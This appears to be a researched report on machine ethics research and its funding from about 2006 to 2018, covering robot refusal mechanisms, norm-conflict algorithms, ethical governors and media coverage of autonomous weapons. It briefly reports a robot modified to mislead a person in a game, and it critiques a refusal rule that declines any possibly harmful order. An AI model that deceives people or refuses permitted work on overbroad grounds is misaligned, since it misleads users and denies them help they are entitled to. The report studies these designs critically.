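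When asked beforehand what the agent should do, about 80 percent or more of participants favored launching, whether the agent was a pilot, a drone or an AI. They wanted the same decision from all three and treated them differently only when assigning blame afterward, so the difference in blame did not reflect the preference for utilitarian machines that the 2015 result suggested. Malle and colleagues thought that participants saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, following orders if he launched and defying a decision his superiors had approved if he canceled. In their view, a machine seemed more independent, so participants neither excused it for obeying nor condemned it as strongly for refusing.

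The third study, with 556 participants, tested this explanation. When the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for canceling fell from over 20 points to 8.5. When the story called the drone "autonomous" only once, people judged it more like the pilot. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but the first narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .07), and the second rests on finding no significant difference, which is weak evidence that none exists.

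The exclusions are another reason for caution, because Malle and colleagues removed everyone who denied that the machine could be a moral agent. This was 29 percent of those who read about the AI and 51 percent of those who read about the drone. They therefore compared ordinary people's judgments of the pilot with those of an unusually receptive half of the people who read about the drone. They replied that most of the people they removed had given the machine little or no blame for either decision, so including them would lower its average blame without changing the pattern.

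*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) discussed the 2015 result alongside a later series of more than 80 randomized experiments by other researchers. Those researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. The experiments support a general difference in how people judge humans and machines, but they did not repeat the team's trolley experiment, and the drone study shows that the difference can take another form.

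### A robot that refuses an order

A robot that acts on moral norms must sometimes refuse instructions. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, gave DIARC a way to do this and explain why. The robot accepts an instruction only if it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, is free to do it now, has an obligation to the person asking, and would break no norm by doing it. Most earlier systems had dealt only with cases where the robot didn't know how to do the task or wasn't able to.

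The last two conditions meet in one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is the result that someone wants. The rule makes φ a goal if the robot has an obligation to bring it about and no permission to leave it undone. The obligation comes from social roles. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, but some goals are reserved for an administrator. The permission comes from a single safety principle, which lets any agent decline to do something that could harm anyone, including the robot itself.

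When a person speaks to the robot, the software runs through four checks:

1. It works out whether the sentence expresses a wish that the robot do something.
2. It looks for a procedure that would achieve the result. If there is none, the robot answers that it does not know how.
3. It applies the rule above. If the rule does not produce a goal, the robot refuses and gives the fact responsible.
4. It starts on the goal and checks whether it has failed. If so, the robot gives the reason, or just says that it cannot do it.

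If nothing goes wrong, the robot says "Okay" and obeys.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this on a Nao, the same small humanoid the Andersons used. The robot sat down and stood up when told to. Then a person told it to walk forward while it faced an edge. Its sonar detected nothing to stand on, so the goal failed at the fourth check, and the robot said there was no support ahead. The software stored that fact, so when the person repeated the order, it failed at the third check, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The software treated the promise as an exception to the safety rule, and the robot accepted the next order and walked.

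The published rules have no test of whether the person is telling the truth or can catch a falling robot. More basically, they do not weigh one consideration against another. The robot is allowed to decline any action that might harm someone, and it always declines when allowed to. If pain counts as harm, the robot medic would refuse to put the Marine's leg in traction unless a programmer had written an exception for medical treatment. The mechanism organizes reasons for refusal well, but its moral content was a placeholder.

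Briggs and Scheutz called this initial work, and they had hand-written the part that chose the explanation. They planned to have online participants rate the robot's answers in many situations, and to run trials in which people ordered a Nao to knock down towers of soda cans. Six years later, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) reviewed the engineering along with studies of how people respond when robots protest. They argued that the phrasing of a refusal matters as well as the decision to refuse.

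The Navy grant may not have paid for the 2015 program. Tufts lists the paper among the project's publications, but the paper contains no funding acknowledgment. Briggs and Scheutz had also published experiments on robot protest in 2014, which they must have begun before the grant or very soon after it.

### Choosing which norm to break

Sometimes every available action breaks some norm. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, handles such conflicts badly. If a robot has two obligations that it cannot fulfill together, the usual axioms let it prove that every action is obligatory, a problem logicians call normative explosion. Reward-based learning avoids this problem, but a robot trained that way has no explicit norms to cite when someone asks why it acted as it did.

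Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, combined the two approaches. They wrote each norm as a pair ⟨w, φ⟩, where w is the norm's weight and φ is a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for stating that something holds at the next step, at some later step or always. "Do not be damaged" becomes G ¬robotDamaged, where G means "at every future step" and ¬ means "not". They modeled the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states in which each action leads to other states with known probabilities. This lets the robot plan even when the outcome of an action is uncertain.

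Their example was a robot vacuum cleaner that shares some rooms with a person. It had four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not be damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

An existing method could find the behavior most likely to satisfy a set of norms written as formulas. When the norms conflict, however, every plan has zero chance of satisfying them all, so the method rates good and terrible plans the same. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot choose, at each step, whether to keep or suspend each norm. A small automaton for each norm tracks whether the robot is complying with it. Suspending the norm freezes its automaton for that step, and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Later penalties count for less, because the method multiplies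 the penalty at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. The aim is to suspend the least important norms for the shortest time.

If the person is in the middle of a sentence and about to walk into a room with a harmful mess on the floor, the robot interrupts to warn them. The penalty for suspending the norm against interrupting for one step is 5, compared with at least 40,000 for allowing an injury.

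The choice of the discount factor γ can matter as much as the weights. For example, cleaning up a mess might damage the robot, breaking the damage norm for one step with a penalty of 200. Leaving the mess forever carries a penalty of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, the total is 10 and the robot leaves the mess alone. If γ is 0.999, the total is 1,000 and the robot should accept the damage. The robot's behavior changes even though the weights on cleanliness and safety stay the same. An engineer who picked γ for technical reasons would be making an ethical choice, possibly without noticing.

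Fixed weights had not worked for the Andersons' MedEthEx. Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights have a simpler task, because a norm is either kept or suspended, never partly satisfied. But the weighted violations are still added together, so enough small ones can outweigh a serious one. Kasenberg and Scheutz also described a strict ranking, in which weights would settle only conflicts between norms of the same rank. The vacuum example used only weights, and the enormous weight given to injuries took the place of the ranking.

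They had chosen the weights themselves. In 2018, Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* presented an algorithm that computes the weights from a list of norms and a record of someone's behavior. But a robot using this method learns the priorities people have, not the ones they should have. In an office where everyone interrupts, it would give little weight to a norm against interrupting.

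The original method ran only in a simulated house. It still meets the requirements of topic 23 more fully than the project's other published methods, because it chooses between norms in an uncertain world and can report which norm it gave up and why.

### Logic for a robot medic

The Rensselaer group's main tool was a family of logics it called cognitive calculi. Ordinary logic can express that a soldier is wounded. A cognitive calculus can also express that the robot knows this, believes a commander wants it to help, and has an obligation to help at a certain time. The group wrote software that searched for proofs in these logics and a parser that translated a limited range of English sentences into them.

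The closest the team came to the robot medic was a simulation in which a robot obligated to give health packs to injured soldiers finds two of them but has only one pack. Researchers led by Alan Winfield had shown that a simple "ethical" robot in a similar position could hesitate until it was too late to save anyone. According to the RAIR Lab, its robot recognizes the dilemma and first looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack in half. If half a pack for each soldier would satisfy its obligations well enough, the robot divides the pack, and otherwise it chooses between the soldiers.

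This usefully prevents paralysis, but the laboratory's account gives no principle for the medic's hard question of which soldier to treat when half a pack would help neither. The simulation also gave the robot facts it would have to discover on a battlefield, including who was injured and what the pack could do.

In another example, the robot "wants" to hurt an enemy prisoner. The group formally defined akrasia, the philosophers' term for acting against one's own better judgment, and had the robot reason that hurting the prisoner would be akratic. The problem is odd because the designers could simply leave out the desire, as Arkin had pointed out about anger and fear. But Rensselaer planned to model emotions such as vengefulness in logic, and a robot that works with angry soldiers might need to understand the temptation even if it never felt it.

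The group also worked on a puzzle about self-knowledge. Three robots are told that two of them have received a pill that stops them from speaking and the third a placebo. When asked which pill it got, one robot says it doesn't know, detects that it has just spoken, and concludes that it must have had the placebo. The laboratory presented this as passing a human test of self-consciousness. The robot draws a correct conclusion about itself from its own action, but a program can do that without any conscious experience.

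The group also worked on more basic problems with language. If a commander tells the robot that the med kit will be at location bravo if the robot needs it, a program that takes this literally stores a conditional, as though the kit's location depended on the robot's need. The group worked on getting the robot to store the fact that the kit will be at bravo.

In 2017 Naveen Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used one of the calculi to formalize the doctrine of double effect. Under this old principle, a person may do something that has both good and bad effects if the act is not forbidden in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good sufficiently outweighs the bad. The Marine's broken leg is a straightforward case. Traction is not forbidden, the medic intends to stop the bleeding, the pain is not what stops it, and a life matters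 more than the pain. In the trolley problem, the doctrine usually permits diverting the train but forbids pushing a man in front of it, because his death or injury would be the means of stopping the train.

The doctrine applies equally to humans and robots, but Malle's experiments suggested that people sometimes blame the two differently for the same act. The researchers originally planned to use experiments on people to guide the logic. Here the results conflict with the doctrine, so someone has to decide whether a robot should follow the doctrine or people's reactions to robots. Psychology cannot settle that, because the reactions might be prejudices.

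### The demonstrations that the team promised

The robot medic would have had to hear an order, see an injured Marine, notice that the situation was ethically charged, choose between conflicting norms, act, and explain itself so that people could judge whether to trust it. The team showed several of these abilities, but only separately. The Nao could refuse and explain, but had only one principle. The vacuum cleaner could rank its norms, but it and the robot with the health pack existed only in simulation.

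Malle's published experiments with human participants did not fill this gap, because they used stories about imaginary agents. In 2016 Malle and Scheutz explained that live experiments on life-and-death decisions are not feasible. They were right about dilemmas such as runaway trains, but researchers could still have asked people to watch a robot settle a minor conflict and then rate its explanation. That test would have been closer to what Malle had described at the start.

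On the published evidence, the integrated demonstration did not take place. The project site at Tufts University still describes the final demonstrations in the future tense, although its list of publications runs to 2019. No title on the list refers to a working robot medic, and the site does not list the final report that MURI teams had to submit. The team may have shown ONR more than it published, since the Rensselaer group presented at two MURI reviews in 2014 alone.

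The team kept part of its promise to release software. The Rensselaer group offered downloads of its simulator, two theorem provers and its English parser, which let other researchers check and reuse the logic.

The length of the publication list is a poor measure of what the grant funded. The list includes papers from 2011 and 2012, which predate the grant, and others on subjects such as spaceflight teams and the ethics of touching soft robots. *AI in the Sky* credits the grant by number, so its funding is clear. For papers that name no funder, such as the one on refusing orders, the list shows only that the team considered the work relevant.

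The project did reasonably well as basic research. It produced a usable formal method for handling conflicting norms and some of the first experiments comparing moral judgments of people and robots. Its researchers also reported a failed replication that many others would have left unpublished. But ONR had also asked for a working demonstration, which was a fair request for $7.5 million. The missing work was mostly integration, which is slow and brings less academic credit than a new algorithm or experiment.

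Some of the team had also begun to doubt that moral dilemmas were the best thing to study. In 2017 Arnold and Scheutz's *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* urged researchers to study a wider range of ethical questions, including how people respond to a robot's body and what happens when robots deal with groups. A robot that helps an elderly person out of bed may never face a dilemma like the runaway train, but it will have to touch someone who might not want to be touched.

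## Civilian and private money for machine ethics, 2006–2018

Matthias Scheutz already had a civilian machine ethics project when the Navy's funding began. In September 2013 NSF began funding Scheutz, Ronald Arkin and Linda Tickle-Degnen, an occupational therapy researcher at Tufts, to develop a robot that would protect the dignity of people with Parkinson's disease. A British research council, the European Commission and a private American institute also paid for research on the ethics of machines in these years, though some of it did not concern machines that apply ethical rules themselves.

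### NSF's award for a robot in Parkinson's care

Parkinson's disease weakens control of muscles, including those in the face. Patients with "facial masking" may feel amused or grateful without showing it. Caregivers can mistake the blank face for apathy or dishonesty. Tickle-Degnen's earlier research had found that even trained professionals react to a blank face when they know they should not. Patients may then feel ashamed and receive worse care.

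NSF split the award between Tufts and Georgia Tech, and Grantome lists $949,924 for Tufts and $587,987 for Georgia Tech, both from 15 September 2013 to 31 August 2019. The total of $1,537,911 was about eight times the Andersons' SGER and EAGER awards combined, and Georgia Tech's share alone was twice the size of Arkin's Army contract.

The money came from the National Robotics Initiative, which President Obama had announced in June 2011. According to NSF's *National Robotics Initiative*, the program aimed to speed up the development and use of robots that work beside people, or "co-robots". The moral part of the project probably came from the researchers. In the abstract they promised a general design with "moral emotional control mechanisms, abstract moral reasoning, and a theory of mind" (a model of what other people think and feel). They would then apply the design to a robot that mediated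 between patients and caregivers.

The abstract also mentions existing software with "ethical control mechanisms" but not who had paid for it. In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, however, Arkin said he planned to reuse the governor and the adaptor from his military project, along with research for Sony and Samsung on how robots can express emotion. The NSF, a civilian agency, was now paying to extend software that he had started with Army funding. In *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a set of slides for a defense industry audience, Arkin (2014) listed three current sources of defense funding, but he put "Ethical Architecture" beside the NSF healthcare award.

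The adaptor needed the smaller change. The military version calculated guilt from the results of the robot's own actions, while the new one would estimate the patient's embarrassment and the caregiver's empathy. If the patient was embarrassed and the caregiver showed too little empathy, the robot would signal this through posture, gesture or distance. Arkin wanted the robot only to show each person accurately what the other was feeling, not to repair the relationship.

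### How the governor changed

The governor was meant for more serious trouble. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin replaced the laws of war with four prohibitions and two obligations from clinical literature.

| Rule | What sets it off | How the robot may respond |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its own average for too long | Asks whether the patient is upset, or suggests calming down |
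| No foul language | The patient uses too many offensive words | The same |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from remarks such as "uh-huh" | The same |
| No withdrawing | The patient stays quiet for too long | Remarks on the silence, asks for an answer or tells a joke |
| Stay for the whole session | A sensor finds the patient's seat empty for too long | Asks the patient to come back |
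| Safety first | The situation matches a listed risk to the patient or caregiver | Warns that it is not safe and asks them to stop |

The old governor mainly allowed or blocked attacks, but the new one has to choose among several responses, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules. The new governor still tests its rules against simple statements based on sensor data, now from microphones, cameras and the seat sensor. When a rule applies, it triggers a set of possible phrases and gestures, and the robot picks from them at random.

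If several rules apply, the robot follows an expert's order of priority, with safety first. If a patient swears while reaching for a pill that the doctor has listed as a risk, the robot says only the safety warning, because it speaks one line at a time. It can add a calming gesture if the two movements do not conflict. It also remembers which responses have failed and stops using them.

The default also changed. The armed robot did not fire unless the governor permitted it, whereas the mediator does nothing unless a rule applies. If its sensors miss a danger, it stays silent, which is reasonable because a caregiver is in the room and can still act.

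A more important difference is whose behavior the rules govern. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) points out that the healthcare governor monitors two people rather than an autonomous system. It still falls within machine ethics, since the robot uses explicit rules to decide when to step in. But those rules set standards for the patient's conduct and hardly any for the robot's, and none forbids the robot to embarrass the patient.

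The rules were also an odd way to protect patients' dignity. Five of the six concern only things the patient does wrong, and none would make the robot respond to a caregiver who yelled or interrupted. One source for the rules on anger was a manual for treating substance abuse, whose advice was to name the unacceptable behavior and its consequences. A soft voice is a common symptom of Parkinson's, so the rule against withdrawing could lead the robot to mistake it for reluctance, much as caregivers misread a masked face.

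A Parkinson's specialist who reviewed the rules warned that the robot's responses must not blame patients. Shim and Arkin revised them, but the problem remained when the team showed videos of the robot to nine older people and interviewed them. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020), in *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, reported that the participants approved of the safety rule but found the other interventions judgmental and commanding. They thought the robot should discreetly alert the caregiver and let that person deal with the situation. One participant said that if the robot told him or her to calm down, "I'd smack him", according to Torres (2017), in *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?*

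Nine people's reactions to actors cannot show how patients would respond over months of care. Their objection is still persuasive because it concerns the basic design, and the specialist had raised much the same point before the robot was ready. The military governor could use rules that governments had already accepted for their own forces, but nobody had agreed on rules for how a patient must behave in front of a robot.

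### Would patients accept a robot at all?

The Tufts half of the project began with that simpler question. In *Are Robots Ready for Administering Health Status Surveys?*, Briggs, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen had a Nao robot and a human interviewer each ask people with Parkinson's half of a standard health questionnaire. The human could use only the phrases available to the robot. Seventeen people took part, but the robot malfunctioned in four interviews, which left 13 to analyze.

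On a five-point scale, participants rated their emotional bond with the robot at 3.87 and with the human at 4.78. The human also scored higher on creating rapport, 4.45 to 3.79. Participants felt equally little embarrassment with both, and Briggs and colleagues concluded that the robot was as good as a human at maintaining dignity.

That conclusion is too strong, because a study of 13 people could easily miss a real difference. The study also did not test moral reasoning, because a hidden researcher was operating the robot. It did show that some patients would discuss their health with a machine, which the project needed to know before going further. But a later robot from the Tufts laboratory, which gave users varying levels of help with a task, got mostly negative results from people with Parkinson's, although university students liked it. One difficulty was adapting it to the patients'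 many existing routines at home.

Another Tufts experiment suggested that a robot could help more gently, without correcting anyone. Participants read about a robot that summarized a patient's progress for a health worker. They thought the patient more competent, honest and self-disciplined when the robot talked about the patient's choices and difficulties instead of compliance with the treatment plan. The aim was to improve how others saw the patient, which was closer to the original problem of the masked face than a rule against yelling was.

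Arkin's laboratory also moved away from fixed rules of conduct. Pettinati and Arkin (2018) presented a model that looked for states of the relationship in which the patient risked indignity and chose a suitable intervention. In a later baseline study, they found that a robot that did not intervene had little influence on people's interactions, and they tested part of the model on the data. This was useful groundwork, but the 2015 plan had anticipated evaluation in a real clinical setting.

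NSF kept funding this line of research. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, described a new three-year project on what a robot should do when ethical theories recommend different actions.

### Winfield's robots and British money

In 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), Britain's main public funder of engineering research, helped bring together a group of experts that included the roboticist Alan Winfield. The group drew up five principles for robotics, one of which was that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. The principles were rules for designers and users, and they gave researchers no particular reason to build robots with ethics of their own.

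Winfield nevertheless tried a very simple version at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. In 2014, he, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu published an experiment with small wheeled robots on a tabletop. One robot had the ethical software, and the others stood in for humans, wandering toward an area that the software treated as a hole in the ground.

The ethical robot carried a simulation of itself, the other robots and the table. About twice a second, it used the simulation to predict what would happen to everyone after each of its possible next moves. If no human was in danger, it continued toward its own goal and avoided the hole. If a human was about to fall in, it chose the move with the best predicted result for the human, even at some risk to itself. In practice, it drove into the human's path so that the human's collision avoidance would turn the human away.

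With one human, the ethical robot succeeded every time. When two headed for the hole at once, it saved neither in 14 of 33 trials and saved one or, occasionally, both in the rest. It chose again at every step, with nothing to commit it to its previous choice, so it could start toward one human, switch to the other and arrive too late for both.

The robot had one rule and two equally good ways to follow it, so it had no conflicting principles to weigh, although reporters described it as paralyzed by a moral dilemma. A programmer could have prevented much of the dithering by making the robot stick with its first choice, but it would then have needed a way to notice when the other human had become easier to save. The experiment's main contribution was to show that a robot could protect someone by predicting consequences, without a list of forbidden acts. Its weakness was that it depended entirely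 on those predictions, and toy robots on a table are far easier to predict than people.

EPSRC's support came through Verifiable Autonomy, a project that ran from 2014 to 2018 and joined Winfield's laboratory with researchers at Sheffield and Michael Fisher's group at the University of Liverpool. The project aimed to work out how to be sure that an autonomous system would make the right decisions. The experiment appeared in the project's first year, so the grant is more likely to have paid for what followed than for the original idea.

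Fisher specialized in formal verification, which uses mathematics to check every situation a program's model allows, rather than only the sample that ordinary testing covers. In one of his group's examples, a pilotless aircraft had to make an emergency landing. The software ranked ethical principles by importance, and the researchers proved that the aircraft would choose the plan with the least serious violations. As with Arkin's governor, the guarantee covered only the reasoning, so the aircraft could still kill people if it misclassified a crowded field as empty.

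Winfield's group moved on to humanoid robots. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes an "Ethical Layer" on top of a robot's existing controller that predicts the outcomes of possible actions and evaluates them against rules based on Asimov's laws. In four experiments, one humanoid robot kept another, which stood in for a person, from harm. The Bristol and Liverpool researchers later built a version that recorded its reasoning and that they could formally verify, which no one had done before for this kind of robot controller.

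The same approach also showed how easily a protective robot can be made harmful. In a guessing game with two buttons, run in a civilian laboratory with no weapons involved, the robot had information about which button would bring a reward and the person did not. The ethical robot steered the person toward the right button. After a small change to how the software scored outcomes, the robot instead competed for the reward or misled the person. A robot has to predict what will hurt people in order to protect them, and someone who alters its goals can use those predictions to harm them.

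### ETHICBOTS and the Future of Life Institute

From late 2005, the European Commission funded ETHICBOTS, a project that Guglielmo Tamburrini coordinated at the University of Naples. The partners studied the ethical problems that arise when people interact closely with robots, software agents and bionic implants, including questions of human dignity, responsibility and privacy. They mainly produced analysis for researchers and policymakers. They did not set out to build a machine that reasoned about ethics, so the project falls under the broader field of robot ethics, and its funding does not belong in a total for machine ethics.

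In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a private American nonprofit concerned with the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence, announced about $7 million in grants for 37 projects to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Most of the money came from a donation by Elon Musk. Many of the projects dealt with technical safety, economics or law. Two were clearly machine ethics. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer at Duke University received $200,000 for one, and Francesca Rossi at the University of Padua received $275,000 for the other. Each grant was larger than the Andersons' two awards of known size combined.

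Conitzer and his colleagues wanted to combine moral principles with data on people's judgments. One of their studies was about kidney exchanges, in which patients whose relatives cannot donate to them swap donors with other patients. An algorithm looks for the set of matches that allows the most transplants, but several sets may tie. The researchers asked people to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. They used the answers to estimate how much weight each kind of patient should get, and the algorithm used these weights to break ties.

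This limited the harm that a bad judgment could do, because the weights could change who received a kidney but not how many people did. But if respondents judged people who drank too harshly, the algorithm still gave those patients too little weight. The Andersons had avoided this problem by asking ethicists, but that meant relying on very few people.

Rossi's group asked when a machine should stop doing what its user wants. It represented the user's preferences and a set of ethical priorities in the same mathematical form and measured the distance between them. The machine followed the user if the distance was small enough, and otherwise looked for a compromise closer to the ethical priorities. Someone still had to answer the hard moral questions of which priorities to use and how much distance to allow.

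### Ethical algorithms for self-driving cars

NSF's next large machine ethics award funded research on autonomous vehicles, which companies were already testing on public roads. Webster (2017), in *Asst. Prof. Nicholas Evans to Lead $556,000 Study*, reported that Evans, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, had won $556,650 over three years. This was about three times the total of the SGER and EAGER awards. CPS-VO's *Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles* dates the project from July 2017 to June 2020, though some press coverage appeared only in 2018.

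The abstract describes a car that detects an unavoidable crash and must choose whether to hit, for example, a crowded bus or a lone motorcyclist. Evans's team, which included philosophers, a transportation engineer and public health modelers, planned to turn ethical theories into algorithms for a car's software, then model how those algorithms affected injuries across whole traffic networks. NSF also asked the team to look at cybersecurity, a rare documented case of a funder adding a question to a machine ethics project.

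Evans began with the simplest rule, which is to always minimize deaths. A car that followed it would drive its only occupant off the road to spare two people in another car, and few customers would buy it. He suggested that the car could first discard every option that would harm its passenger and then choose the one that did least harm to others. Taken literally, this rule would let a busload of children die to save the passenger from a bruise. Evans recognized this and said most people would accept a minor injury to prevent serious ones to 20 or 30 schoolchildren. His rule was a starting point for asking how much risk a passenger should bear.

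*Modelling Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles Using Crash Data* combined ethical theories with records of real crashes. It modeled three situations and compared what different theories implied about how far a car may favor its own occupants. Theories that seemed to conflict sometimes gave more similar answers once the researchers knew the car's actual options and their likely results. The researchers also warned that thought experiments may draw out preferences that people would not hold if they knew the real risks, which is a problem for research that relies on trolley problems.

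They also argued that copying even the most ethical human driver would not be enough, because a self-driving car may have options that no human driver has. The paper was a proof of principle that offered guidance to designers of car software. If a manufacturer used it to decide in advance the right response to each kind of crash, the car would be an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, and its designers would have done the moral reasoning.

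## How military money affected the field's public image

NSF, the Army and the Navy all paid for research on machines that apply ethical rules, but journalists usually covered the military projects as weapons stories. That was fair in Arkin's case, because his robots were armed. The Navy project's main examples were about injured people and rescue, so the coverage of its grant is better evidence of how military funding affects a field's image.

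### Reports on Arkin's work, 2008–2009

"Killer robots" appeared in headlines five years before anyone launched a campaign to stop them. In February 2008 Noel Sharkey, the British roboticist who warned that armed forces might use ethicists as cover, spoke at a conference in London. Reuters' *Killer robots pose threat* (2008) reported his fear that falling costs would soon put robot weapons within reach of extremist groups. *New Scientist*'s story on the same talk, quoted in CounterVortex's *Scientists want moratorium in "robot race"*, contrasted Sharkey's alarm with the view of another expert, almost certainly Arkin, that robot soldiers could perhaps be more ethical than human ones. The phrase thus came from coverage of a critic rather than of Army-funded research.

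Arkin's project soon got plenty of coverage too. After *The New York Times* wrote about it in November 2008, Carnegie Council's *Robots, the Battlefield, and Ethics* (2008) asked readers whether they would prefer a robot or a human to decide about civilian casualties. A year later the newspaper's magazine included "Guilty Robots" in its annual ideas issue. Opinio Juris's *"Guilty Robots" in NYT Magazine Ideas 2009 Issue* (2009) quoted the magazine asking readers to imagine robots that obeyed injunctions like Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative "with a sense of moral duty". Arkin's software only applied written rules and had no sense of duty.

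An MSNBC story, quoted in the blog post *Robot warriors to get a guide to ethics* (2009), described the governor as a package that "tells robots when and what to fire". The description was partly accurate, because the governor chose the weapon and the point of release in the convoy demonstration, but it made a device for preventing unlawful attacks sound like the opposite.

Some of the grand language came from Arkin himself, not from journalists. In a passage that Schneier quoted, he had described his design as "the beginnings of an ethical robotic warfighter". In July 2009 Georgia Tech publicized two interviews with him, under the titles *Giving Robots a Humane Touch* and *On Building Ethical Military Robots*. Arkin sometimes qualified his claims. When he told HistoryNet in 2008 that robots could exercise better ethical judgment than soldiers, he added, "I'm not talking 2008—I'm talking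 in the future."

### Human Rights Watch and the ethical governor

For several years the argument about banning such weapons stayed among specialists. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers that Sharkey chaired, proposed a prohibition in 2010. According to the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Article 36 was the first nongovernmental organization to suggest an outright ban, in April 2012. Human Rights Watch, a much larger organization, joined them that November. Its *Losing Humanity* (2012), a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a treaty against weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Ethik und Militär's *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons* (2014), international attention began to grow rapidly at that time.

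Human Rights Watch treated Arkin's governor as the leading technical proposal for keeping an autonomous weapon within the law. Its summary was accurate on the main points and included Arkin's view that it was too early to know whether the method would work. But it attributed the governor to "proponents of fully autonomous weapons", which made Arkin look more committed to the weapons than his caveats suggest.

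It then rejected the governor, mainly because a robot could not reliably tell civilians from fighters or make the human judgments the law requires. In one example, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person would recognize her fear and the children's game, while a robot might see two armed individuals and someone running toward it.

To support this argument, Human Rights Watch cited the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello. They had written that identifying combatants often means working out people's intentions, and that a system without emotions could not use its own states to predict anyone else's. Bello ran the Navy's program and had just invited universities to study moral cognition, so a Navy official had helped to supply the case against the Army's best-known work on machine ethics. Human Rights Watch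 and Bello agreed that machines did not understand people well enough, but Human Rights Watch saw this as a reason for a ban, while Bello saw it as a reason for research.

*Losing Humanity* appeared on 19 November 2012, nearly six weeks after the Navy's deadline for white papers, so topic 23 was not a response to it. But by the time the winners announced their project, the public argument about autonomous weapons had become much more intense.

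### The campaign and the United Nations

A coalition of nongovernmental organizations, coordinated by Human Rights Watch, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, Christof Heyns, the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, called for national moratoria the next month. In November the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to hold a meeting of experts. According to Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), 44 countries spoke publicly on the subject for the first time that year. Wareham was the campaign's coordinator, so her account is partisan, though detailed.

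The meeting opened in Geneva on 13 May 2014, with more than 80 governments present. Arkin and Sharkey debated each other on the first afternoon. Both had presented papers at a Red Cross meeting in March, which the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014) records.

Arkin called humans "the weakest point in the kill chain" and argued that robots could save civilian lives if properly developed and used. He thought a ban was premature, but said armies should deploy only weapons that could comply with the laws of war. He supported a moratorium until governments agreed on definitions and knew whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. Sharkey replied that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to distinguish civilians from combatants. He also accused Arkin of imagining a single country using the weapons in limited circumstances. Sharkey expected them to spread widely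 and said nobody could predict what would happen when rival machines met.

In Wareham's account, all the questions went to Arkin. Jody Williams, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, asked when the "military industrial complex" had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. A Chinese delegate, speaking personally, worried about designing "even more lethal ways of killing". The delegate from Sierra Leone asked why Arkin was optimistic about machines taking human life.

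Arkin supported a moratorium, which made him more moderate than the debate format suggested. Even his own university titled its announcement *Arkin Debates "Killer Robots" at UN* (2014) and said he and his opponent would discuss the "necessity" of such machines.

Wareham's report includes a selection of press coverage. Of the first 34 headlines, dated 9 to 14 May, 31 contain "killer robots", its French equivalent or a close variant such as "killer Robocops". The campaign had reason to choose articles that used its own phrase, so the share across all coverage was probably lower. Still, the list includes the BBC, *The Washington Post*, *Le Monde*, the Associated Press and *The Wall Street Journal*. Only one of the 34 headlines, "Killer Robots Could Be More Humane than Humans", from the technology site Motherboard, gave Arkin's argument.

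### How the Navy grant became part of the story

News of the Navy grant came out in the same few days. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) appeared on 9 May, the day the BBC previewed the Geneva meeting. Patrick Tucker's article for Defense One, a military news site, came out on 13 May, the day of the debate. Tucker opened by connecting the grant with the discussion at the United Nations, and later quoted both Arkin and Sharkey, neither of whom was on the Navy team.

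The project's own statement of purpose was much less dramatic and did not mention weapons or war. According to Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, the purpose was to identify the "logical, cognitive, and social underpinnings of human moral competence", model them, and demonstrate new ways for robots to reason and act ethically. Bello told Tucker that the systems he had in mind would be much more widely useful in first response, search and rescue, and medicine.

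The headlines varied:

- Defense One: "Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals"
- Slashdot, a technology site: "US Navy wants smart robots with morals, ethics"
- *WORLD*, a Christian magazine: "Teaching U.S. military robots right from wrong"
- *Reason*, a libertarian magazine: "The Problem of Military Robot Ethics"
- GCN, a magazine about government technology: "Can we delegate moral decisions to robots?"
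- Electronic Design, a trade magazine: "Researchers try to teach robots to be good"

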